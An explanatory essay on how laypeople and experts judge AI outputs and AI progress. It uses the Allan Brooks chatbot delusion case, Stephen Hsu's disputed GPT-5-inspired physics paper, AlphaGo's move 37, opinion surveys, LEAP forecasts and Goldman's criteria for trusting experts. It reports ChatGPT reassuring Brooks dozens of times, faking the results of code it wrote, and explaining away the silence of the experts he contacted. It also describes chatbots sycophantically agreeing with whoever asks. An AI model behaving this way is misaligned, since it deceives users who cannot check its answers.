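
When a proof assistant or quick calculation can't settle whether an answer is right, people rely on other cues, such as its tone, a second chatbot's agreement or a journal's approval. A few well-documented cases show how these cues can mislead people outside experiments, but not how often they do, because reporters and bloggers pick out the striking cases and nobody counts the rest.

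### Three weeks of failed checks

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter living outside Toronto, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT about the number. Within days he believed that he and the chatbot had invented "chronoarithmics", a new kind of mathematics in which numbers change over time. He also came to believe that it could break the encryption that protects global payments. Hill and Freedman (2025) analysed a transcript of more than 3,000 pages for their New York Times article, *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral*. Milton (2026) describes the order of events in more detail in *Man vs. Machine*.

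Brooks had not finished high school, and he had doubts from the first night. He tried several checks:

| What Brooks did | What came back | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT for a reality check, more than 50 times | Reassurance every time | ChatGPT was judging its own story |
| Sent screenshots to four friends | Enthusiasm | They seem to have liked the idea without checking the mathematics |
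| Ran code that ChatGPT supplied | Reports of success | He couldn't read the code, and ChatGPT faked results |
| Wrote to security experts and government agencies | One reply | ChatGPT explained the silence as a sign of how serious the findings were |
| Asked Google's Gemini a leading question | If the theory was viable, he was a genius | The answer assumed the point in doubt |

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages. A checker that approves nearly everything provides almost no evidence that an idea is right, even when someone asks it repeatedly.

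The look of the answers also misled him. Terence Tao, who examined the ideas for Hill and Freedman, said that chatbots' long, polished replies, often in numbered lists, look structured and rigorous. The formulas and programs did not persuade Tao, who noticed that they mixed the precise technical meanings of words with their informal ones. Mathematicians treat this as a warning sign, but a reader who knows only the informal meanings can't see it.

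Yet a non-specialist could have tested the boldest claim, because anyone who can break standard encryption should be able to read a short message that somebody else has encrypted. The one expert who replied may have had such a test in mind. Hill and Freedman describe a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof, while Milton describes a cryptography expert who sent Brooks puzzles to crack and then stopped responding. The test works only if an outsider sets the puzzle and confirms the solution, whereas Brooks had been relying on ChatGPT's reports of its own success.

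On 24 May Brooks asked Gemini again, this time framing the question as a neutral hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He spent the next half hour passing messages between the two chatbots, until ChatGPT replied that its own claims were false.

Hill and Freedman think Gemini gave the better answer because its conversation was new, whereas ChatGPT had built up the story over weeks. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 parts of the ChatGPT conversation to continue, and both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. But Brooks's earlier question to Gemini was presumably also in a new conversation, and Gemini did not challenge the theory then. The neutral wording of his later question probably mattered too.

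Brooks still had not found an error in the mathematics. He had switched his trust from one chatbot to another, and the second happened to be right. Gemini based its answer on how implausible the story was. Implausibility is a good guide to most claims of this kind, but it would also count against a real breakthrough.

Brooks's lack of training may not fully explain his belief. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode, though Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Several of his friends also came to believe in the discovery. By January 2026 he was overseeing a support group of more than 200 people, including relatives of those affected. The group's size doesn't show how common such cases are among ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 700 million a week in August 2025, because most people who believe a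 wrong answer never join a support group.

### Tests for a supposed breakthrough

In September 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and reasoning, published advice for people in Brooks's position. eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, proposes three steps:

1. Give a written account of the idea to a leading model that has never seen it, with memory and personalisation switched off. Don't mention that the idea is yours, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
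2. Turn the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis. Register what it predicts, then run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version you can, and ask other people for feedback.

Brooks's last question to Gemini was close to eggsyntax's step 1. eggsyntax also warns against showing a critical answer to the original chatbot, because it may explain the criticism away. Brooks did show Gemini's criticism to ChatGPT, which defended itself at first, but he kept taking its defence back to Gemini.

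Passing step 1 doesn't make an idea likely to be real. Suppose one claimed breakthrough in 1,000 is real, and a fresh model accepts 80% of the real ones and 10% of the others. An idea that passes then has about a 0.8% chance of being real, up from 0.1%. So the later steps matter, and eggsyntax says even an idea that survives the first two steps may well be wrong.

A fresh model can also give flattering answers. In the comments, eggsyntax wrote that they planned to stop recommending Gemini, the chatbot that had helped Brooks recognize his mistake, because its answers were too sycophantic even with the suggested prompt.

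eggsyntax concedes that step 2 doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics. A Lean proof could now do the same job, provided somebody competent checks the formal statement. Chronoarithmics might have failed before anyone attempted a proof, because Lean requires an exact definition of every term.

### A published paper that physicists still dispute

Specialist training doesn't always enable people to judge AI answers correctly. In late 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu announced what he thought was the first published theoretical physics article whose main idea came from an AI. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu credits the idea to GPT-5 and notes that *Physics Letters B* accepted the article after peer review.

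In ordinary quantum mechanics, the law that moves a system forward in time doesn't depend on the system's current state, a property called *linearity*. Some physicists have explored nonlinear versions, in which the law does depend on the state. *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) examines whether these can be compatible with relativity. Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so a theory should give the same predictions however one slices spacetime into successive moments.

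GPT-5 suggested using an approach due to Tomonaga and Schwinger, in which one pushes a slice forward a little at a single point. If two points $x$ and $y$ are too far apart for light to travel between them in time, it shouldn't matter which one moves first. Let $H_x$ be the ordinary contribution to the law at $x$ and $N_x$ the state-dependent addition. The order doesn't matter if

$$[H_x + N_x,\; H_y + N_y] + i\hbar\,(\delta_y N_x - \delta_x N_y) = 0.$$

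The square brackets mean $[A,B] = AB - BA$, and $\delta_y N_x$ is how much a push at $y$ changes the addition at $x$.

Hsu applied this condition to three nonlinear theories. Two of them, in which the addition at one point depends on averages at other points, failed. The third, a local version in which the addition depends only on the average at the same point, passed on the assumption that operations at distant points can be carried out in either order. Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution would undermine that assumption, so the local version would fail as well.

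Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the condition detects the wrong property:

| Theory | Local | Nonlocal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | passes | fails |
| Nonlinear | passes, given Hsu's assumption | fails |

Whether a theory passes depends on whether it is local. Linearity makes no difference.

Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had identified a different problem some 35 years earlier. Suppose Alice and Bob share two entangled particles whose spins always turn out to be opposite, and the law for Bob's particle includes a term proportional to its own average spin. Before Alice measures, that average is zero, so the term is zero too. If Alice finds her spin up, Bob's must be down, so its average becomes −1 and the term takes effect at once, however far away Bob is. Hsu's condition misses this effect because it leaves out measurements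 on entangled particles.

Oppenheim knew the earlier work but did not see the flaw immediately. The first version of Oppenheim's *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) called the paper unnecessary but gave no reason to think it wrong. An update on 7 December added that the criterion was unrelated to the problem it was meant to solve.

In a comment on that post, Hsu replied that researchers still propose nonlinear theories and that the question deserves a closer look using quantum field theory. He suggested that the new conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought, since they rule out a model by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran, who believe it escapes the older objection. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the paper was unnecessary, but it doesn't explain why a test of nonlinearity should depend on locality.

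Other physicists disagreed in other ways. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, called the central idea neat and thought that ruling out the Kaplan–Rajendran model could be useful, but found the argument about the local version inconclusive. Kajuri also pointed to an older result by Torre and Varadarajan suggesting that the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation isn't well defined. Hsu answered that this result concerns evolution between distant slices, whereas the paper's condition concerns tiny pushes. Woit, in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, called the paper nonsense, though "not obviously nonsense". In the comments, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who had not read the paper in detail, thought that was harsh.

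Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, also rejected Hsu's central claim, but on different grounds. Diósi calculated that the local version does satisfy Hsu's condition, and concluded that this version is consistent with relativity's freedom to choose slices even though it allows faster-than-light signals. Oppenheim says the same theory violates relativity. The two critics agree that Hsu's condition fails to exclude the local version, but disagree about whether it should. Diósi still disputed part of Hsu's reasoning in September 2026, in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*.

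Hsu used some AI models to propose steps and others to check them, rather than simply trusting GPT-5, and he took responsibility for the whole paper. In The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he warned that even experts can miss an AI's mistakes. Agreement between models is weak evidence that a result is correct if they tend to miss the same errors. When Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, none found the flaw until he prompted them further. GPT-5.1 then told him that his challenge was "exactly the right one", which isn't strong evidence either, since chatbots often agree with whoever is asking.

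Peer review was a better cue, but it didn't settle the dispute. According to the notes for *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold, a referee prompted him to test the Kaplan–Rajendran model. So the referee had engaged with the calculations, whereas Oppenheim's objection is about what they measure. Specialists' first verdicts can be unreliable even when they have good reason to be careful, as with the First Proof solution that OpenAI endorsed and then withdrew. In the Hsu dispute, a non-specialist sees a peer-reviewed paper and several fluent criticisms that partly contradict one another, and can safely conclude only that the result is contested.

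### A correct answer that looks like a mistake

People can also mistake good machine output for an error. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players normally make this kind of move on the fourth line, because pressing from the fifth lets the opponent secure too much territory underneath.

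Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, called AlphaGo's move very strange. His co-commentator, Chris Garlock, thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play there about once in 10,000 times. As the fighting spread, the stone turned out to be well placed, and Lee eventually resigned.

The commentators judged the move by how closely it resembled strong human play. That usually works for judging a human player's moves, but AlphaGo had also learned from millions of games against itself. A strange move wasn't reliably a brilliant one, either. In the fourth game, AlphaGo misjudged its position after an ingenious move by Lee, played several moves that looked bad and were bad, and lost.

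In Go, the result soon shows who played better, though it doesn't prove that any single move was the best one. Research has no set point at which an answer is shown to be right or wrong. In early 2026, a group of physicists received a surprising AI answer about interactions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had often assumed that the quantities involved were zero. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula in which they weren't, and another AI system proved it after running for 12 hours. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), the group then spent a week breaking down the solution and checking the calculations by hand. OpenAI reports that the formula also agreed with a standard step-by-step method for building such quantities and with a known rule for what happens when a particle's energy becomes very small. The results of these checks depend directly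 on whether the formula is right, unlike the answer's tone or its resemblance to earlier work.

The physicists took the surprising answer seriously enough to check it. Clear cases from 2025 or 2026 in which specialists dismissed a correct AI proof and later accepted it are harder to find, but such dismissals aren't necessarily rare. A correct answer that nobody reads may never come to light, whereas someone who accepts a wrong answer may later discover the error. One reader of the LessWrong post had been developing a theory with AI's help and felt "crushed and humiliated" by the list of warning signs, but kept working on the theory. The experts this reader wrote to never replied, though they might equally have ignored a sound theory.

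## How the public judges AI progress, and what it can reasonably infer

Few people referee an AI-written proof or test an AI's knowledge of physics. Most rely on their own use of AI, the news and other people for a general impression of whether it is improving. Pollsters have asked about AI many times, but usually about its effects on society rather than how capable it is or how fast it is improving.

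### What the surveys show

The best-known comparison of expert and public views on AI comes from the Pew Research Center. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, and it surveyed AI experts separately. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to be at least somewhat good for the country over the following 20 years. It also reports that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. These answers are a poor guide to what people think AI can do, because someone can believe that AI is improving fast and dread the result.

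The size of the gap also depends on who answers the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and a public comparison group through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The spring 2026 survey also covered AI's impact over 20 years.

| Survey | Public, positive | Experts, positive |
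|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | 17% | 56% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) | 42% | 57.5% |
| *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) | 10% | 33% |

The public groups in the first two surveys differ by 25 points, more than the 15.5-point gap between LEAP's public and its experts. LEAP's public consists largely of people who were especially engaged participants in earlier research, reweighted to match the US population. Reweighting can correct for traits such as age, but probably not for enjoying forecasting surveys. The experts in the last row are AI practitioners, and they were much less positive than Pew's experts.

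*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 US adults interviewed in late September thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. People who believed AI had stalled would be unlikely to say it was developing too fast, so most Americans probably don't believe it has stalled.

However, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing "too quickly", and that gap is presumably too large to be explained by Democrats being better at noticing AI's improvement in chemistry. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar division a week earlier, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. People asked about the pace of AI development may be thinking of jobs, data centres or politicians.

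### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

LEAP's forecasting questions come closer to measuring what people believe about capability, because respondents give numbers that will turn out to be right or wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys of a panel of 339 experts. The table adds results from a later survey in April and May 2026. FrontierMath is a set of problems like those that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days.

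| Median forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI by 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which that task length reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2037 |

Experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions, but the two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If chance means 50%, the expert predicts faster progress in about 58 of 100 such pairs. Carelessness among the public doesn't seem to explain the difference, because members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies expected about as much progress as those who had forecast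 badly.

The two rows on software tasks show that the public and the experts had almost the same view of the near future but disagreed about how much progress would slow after that. Task length here is the time a human expert would need. The best model was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the public predicted 3 hours by December, which means doubling in a little over eight months. At that pace, AI would reach 8 hours around the end of 2027. The experts' forecast for December implies a date a few months earlier. So both groups expected progress to slow down from these rates, and the public expected it to slow drastically.

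Even the near-term forecasts were probably too low. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

Experts and the public gave nearly the same forecasts on one question about very hard mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous open problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The survey closed on 15 September 2025. A year later, OpenAI released its proof on the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis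 followed in November.

A 10% forecast isn't refuted when the event happens. Some respondents also gave low numbers because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which is unrelated to AI's mathematical ability. Still, the experts had no visible advantage on the question where one might have expected expertise to matter most.

### Measured progress and the supposed plateau

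After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators concluded that AI progress had flattened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the trend had changed on four measures: Epoch AI's own capabilities index, METR's task lengths, a combined mathematics index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the scores of models released over the following six months.

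Progress had sped up on the first three. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up in the same way. Someone who uses AI mainly for advice or writing could therefore have been right that it was improving slowly in those uses.

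The plateau story was understandable when it appeared. Epoch AI's index rose by 4.4 points in the four months from o1 to o3 and by 2.9 points in the next four, from o3 to GPT-5. A person following only the index in August 2025 might have suspected a mild slowdown, though not a stall. The index then rose by 5.6 points in the six months to Claude Opus 4.6. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026), Kirgis, who tests how reliable AI agents are, thought it had been reasonable in the summer of 2025 to believe that some progress had stalled, but considered the strongest version of that claim refuted by March 2026.

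Experts were unsure that summer too, although one widely quoted figure is easy to misread. Murphy and colleagues write that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that experts were asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description in 2030. An answer of 23% could come from an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, or from one who saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist would call it rapid. The answers don't show which the experts believed.

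### Whether opinion moved after the autumn of 2026

De Toffoli and Duede date the start of the run of mathematical results to May 2026, when AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. No published survey seems to have asked the public the same question about AI's abilities before and after that autumn's results. The two September polls ended before OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof, and their questions were about AI's pace and risk, not its abilities.

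On 21 November, the day after the Riemann announcement, YouGov asked Americans whether AI will be able to solve math problems that the best human mathematicians can't (*Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems*, 2026). A single poll taken after the announcement can't show whether opinions changed. The question was also about the future, so people who had read the news and people who had always expected AI to solve such problems could both answer yes.

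The closest thing to a repeated measurement comes from LEAP and ends in May. LEAP asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's by 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25. The public's shift is very small for a period in which the measured trends were steep. People may not have noticed the new models, or they may have noticed them but not thought that better models would change society much.

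Commentators reacted to the Riemann proof in opposite ways. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expected people to look back on it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in a very difficult mental endeavour. An essay on the sports and culture site Defector, *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026), said of the announcement, "That doesn't mean anything. It could have been pre-IPO." The apparent suspicion is that a company about to sell shares has a reason to announce triumphs. Neither reaction shows what most people thought.

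### Is missing expertise the reason?

People's inability to check AI answers can't be the main reason why the public participants in LEAP expected slower progress than the experts. Most economists and policy researchers can't check a research-level answer in number theory either. Yet Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff, and these were rarely statistically significant.

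LEAP also surveys *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting mostly geopolitical events. In 2025 they expected slightly less progress than the experts did. By spring 2026 they had raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 0.39, about twice as much as the experts had, and they expected AI to complete 8-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Skill at forecasting doesn't qualify someone to referee a proof, so the superforecasters probably followed the published results closely and revised their forecasts as those results changed.

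That leaves open why ordinary users see little improvement when they use the models. They may lack the expertise to recognize it, but there are four other possible explanations. Users may ask only easy questions, use older or free models, or remember the silly mistakes. They may also care about whether AI is useful to them, which needn't have much to do with how hard a question it can answer.

The first two combine with missing expertise by multiplication. Let $s$ be the share of a user's questions that are hard, and $m$ the share that go to the new model instead of the old one. If the new model is better only at hard questions, the share of answers that the user accepts rises by

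$$\Delta A = s\,m\,(p_2 - p_1)(h - f).$$

Suppose one question in five is hard, the user sends half of the hard questions to the new model, accuracy on those questions rises by 50 percentage points, and discrimination is 0.20. Approval then rises by one percentage point. It would rise by two points if the user always chose the new model, and by five if the user either asked only hard questions or judged every answer perfectly. It would rise by the full 50 points only if all three changes happened together. Because these factors multiply, the small rise in approval can't be attributed to any one of them alone.

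Conspicuous mistakes can lower a user's opinion of a model even as the model improves. Kirgis describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out how to play noughts and crosses with someone on an online whiteboard, by sending commands to the whiteboard's software, and then lost the game. A user who doesn't program would see the loss without appreciating the skill needed to play on the whiteboard at all.

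Statistics about mistakes can also be misleading. According to Kirgis, more capable models tend to have higher "hallucination rates" on one test, which divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers and declined questions. Suppose an old model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25, while a new one gets 80 right, gets 15 wrong and declines five. The rate rises from 50% to 75%, although the new model makes fewer mistakes. However, the new model declines less often when it doesn't have the right answer, which is a drawback for users who can't check its answers.

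A model's usefulness can lag behind its ability because long jobs require several tasks in a row to succeed. A model that succeeds at half of its tasks will complete three in a row only 12.5% of the time, and Kirgis regards such a model as essentially useless for long jobs. At an 80% success rate, it completes all three 51% of the time. A person who needs the whole sequence to work may therefore see little value for a long time and then a sudden improvement.

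Different evidence would support each explanation:

| Explanation | What would support it | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | Users notice the gain once someone hands them hard questions | Experiments that supplied hard questions found low discrimination |
| Weaker models | Users of free models notice once they get the newest one | Karpathy's account of two groups of users, but no experiment |
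| Conspicuous mistakes | Ratings rise when the silly mistakes are removed and hard answers stay the same | Individual examples |
| Usefulness | Opinion follows time saved more closely than test scores | Little that compares the two directly |
| Missing expertise | Users notice only when specialists' marks accompany the answers | Low discrimination in experiments, mostly with models from 2022 to 2024 |

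A single experiment could test most of this. Researchers would give several hundred people an old and a new model, both unnamed. Half the participants would ask their own questions and half would receive hard ones, and some people in each half would also see specialists' marks on the answers. Everyone would then say which model was better and by how much. Lack of expertise would be a serious obstacle if people with hard questions noticed the improvement only when they saw the marks, but not if they noticed it without them. No one seems to have published such an experiment with current models.

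### Five kinds of evidence about experts

If people can't judge the answers, they can still judge the people who make claims about them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Two supposed experts disagree, and a novice who doesn't know the subject has to decide which one to believe. Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rival's
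2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the experts by people qualified to make them, including credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records.

Novices can rarely tell whether an expert's arguments are sound, but Goldman thinks they can sometimes notice when only one side answers the other's objections. He warns that quick, smooth replies may only show skill at debating. With claims about AI, a novice can also check what an announcement leaves out, even without knowing any mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, lists facts that announcements often omit: how many attempts the AI made, how much people helped it, how much computing it used, and whether the literature already contained part of the answer.

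LEAP's panelists gave written arguments for and against the view that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize problem. Doubters noted that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that such problems need new concepts. Optimists noted that mathematics is easy to verify and that AI was improving quickly on tests. A novice in 2025 could have followed both arguments without having a good way to weigh them.

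*Agreement* among experts deserves less weight than people usually give it. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims about AI progress and 20% of false ones. One endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by $0.8/0.2 = 4$. If a second expert of the same quality independently reaches the same view, the odds rise to 16 times the original. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, then once the first has endorsed a claim, the second will too, whether or not it is true, so the second endorsement leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman gives the example of a guru with devoted followers, whose agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own word.

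Most real cases lie between full independence and pure copying. If the second expert copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half, the second endorsement comes with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.6 when it is false, so it raises the odds that the claim is true by a factor of only 1.5. Ten newspapers that report one company's press release are close to pure copying, and researchers who all read the same leaderboard are only partly independent. The experts, superforecasters and public in LEAP's survey gave similar forecasts for the Millennium Prize problems, but they had much the same public information, so their agreement added little evidence.

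Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people with opposed interests. The Fields medallists who condemned the AI companies' use of famous problems had a strong motive to deny that AI could solve them, but they did not deny it.

Credentials help only if they are relevant to the question. A number theorist is well placed to judge whether a proof is correct, but not necessarily to predict how soon AI will produce the next one. One expert on LEAP's panel cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI released its proof about 15 months later. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites research finding that experts' predictions tend to be only slightly more accurate than other people's.

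*Interests* are the easiest of the five for an outsider to see. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to much of the test, including solutions. Epoch AI, which built the test, disclosed the funding only around the time OpenAI announced o3's record score in December 2024. Epoch AI had held back some problems, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the others. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, but a novice can reasonably give more weight to tests whose questions the company has never seen, and check whether the model's lead is similar on those.

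A company can also benefit from a low score. OpenAI has an internal test of engineering problems that each delayed its work by more than a day. In early 2026, the best model solved less than a tenth of them. Kirgis notes that OpenAI has a strong incentive to set a low baseline so it can report a dramatic improvement later.

The suspicion in Defector follows the same kind of reasoning, and it would be sensible for an announcement no one had checked. It is a weak objection to the Riemann proof, because people with no stake in Anthropic could run the check themselves. People can also discount a claim too heavily because of the speaker's interests. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. LEAP reports that optimistic panelists treated this as strong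 evidence, while pessimistic ones ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. The problem was the one on fluid flow, and a different company released the proof about two months after the year and a half had passed.

For claims about AI, *track record* is probably the most useful of the five. Goldman argues that novices can use it even when they can't judge an expert's claims at the time, because some of those claims become easy to check later. Few people can calculate when the next eclipse will be, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Forecasts about AI can be checked in the same way if they name a date and an outcome that outsiders can confirm.

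Predictions of AI progress have so far erred in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. AI did so that month. Together with the Millennium Prize and task-length forecasts, this suggests that even well-informed people have underestimated AI in mathematics and programming. The leaders of AI companies have overestimated progress at least once. Kirgis wrote in March 2026 that OpenAI's Sam Altman had predicted hallucination would be solved by then, but that it definitely had not been.

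So a novice has some reason to adjust independent experts' forecasts upwards in mathematics and programming, and much less reason to do so elsewhere. Murphy and colleagues note that most of the panel rejected company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition, to arrive in 2050, if it arrived this century at all. These forecasts can't be scored yet, and experts who were too cautious about mathematics aren't necessarily too cautious about everything.

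### When "you can't see it" protects hype

The claim that expert-level progress is invisible is convenient for anyone selling AI. If a customer says that a new model seems no better than the old one, the company can reply that the customer isn't qualified to tell, even if the model hasn't improved. Because this reply could excuse any disappointing product, there is reason to suspect that the claim is a way of protecting hype from refutation.

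The objection is right about that use of the argument. Showing that users can't see progress removes one reason to think it has stalled, but gives no reason to think it hasn't. A company that makes only this argument has given no evidence of progress. Lovely's essay also cited test results.

But people who can see the difference between models' answers can test the claim that a model has improved. Three precautions make the test hard to rig. The questions should be unpublished, so that the model can't have learned the answers. Referees should not know which system wrote which answer. The organisers should set the pass mark, and decide what will count as failure, before anyone sees the results. First Proof took the first two precautions, and its later batches also set out grading rules.

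Suppose an old model solves 40% of research problems, and its maker claims the new one solves 80%. Before the test, everyone agrees that solving at least eight of ten new problems will count as evidence for the claim. The new model has about a 68% chance of doing this if the claim is true, but a 1.2% chance if it is no better than the old model. A success would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the claim by about 55, and only the referees would need to understand the proofs.

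The advance agreement matters as much as the referees. Tao warns that most public evidence about AI and mathematics suffers from severe reporting bias, because people announce successes and not failures. If the maker privately tried 20 such sets of problems and published only the best result, it would have about a 22% chance of getting at least one set with eight passes, even if the AI had not improved. The published success would look the same as one from a test agreed in advance, but it would multiply the odds that the AI had improved by less than five. Outsiders can guard against this by asking who chose the problems and whether the organisers had promised to publish the result whatever it was.

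Claims of this kind sometimes fail. OpenAI thought a First Proof solution was likely to be correct but withdrew it after specialists examined it. Where nobody has done such a test, as in many fields without a quick way to check answers, outsiders should treat a claim that a model has improved as unproven, however expert the person making it sounds.

The argument also applies to enthusiasts. If a lawyer can't tell whether a page of quantum field theory is right, the lawyer's amazement at a new model's physics is weak evidence, just as disappointment would be. People who post a chatbot's derivation and call it brilliant often can't tell whether it is right. Tao describes a similar problem in research mathematics. Websites that collect unsolved problems have received dozens of AI-written proofs, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert has yet volunteered to check the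 proof, and in several cases the submitters have said they aren't qualified to check it themselves.
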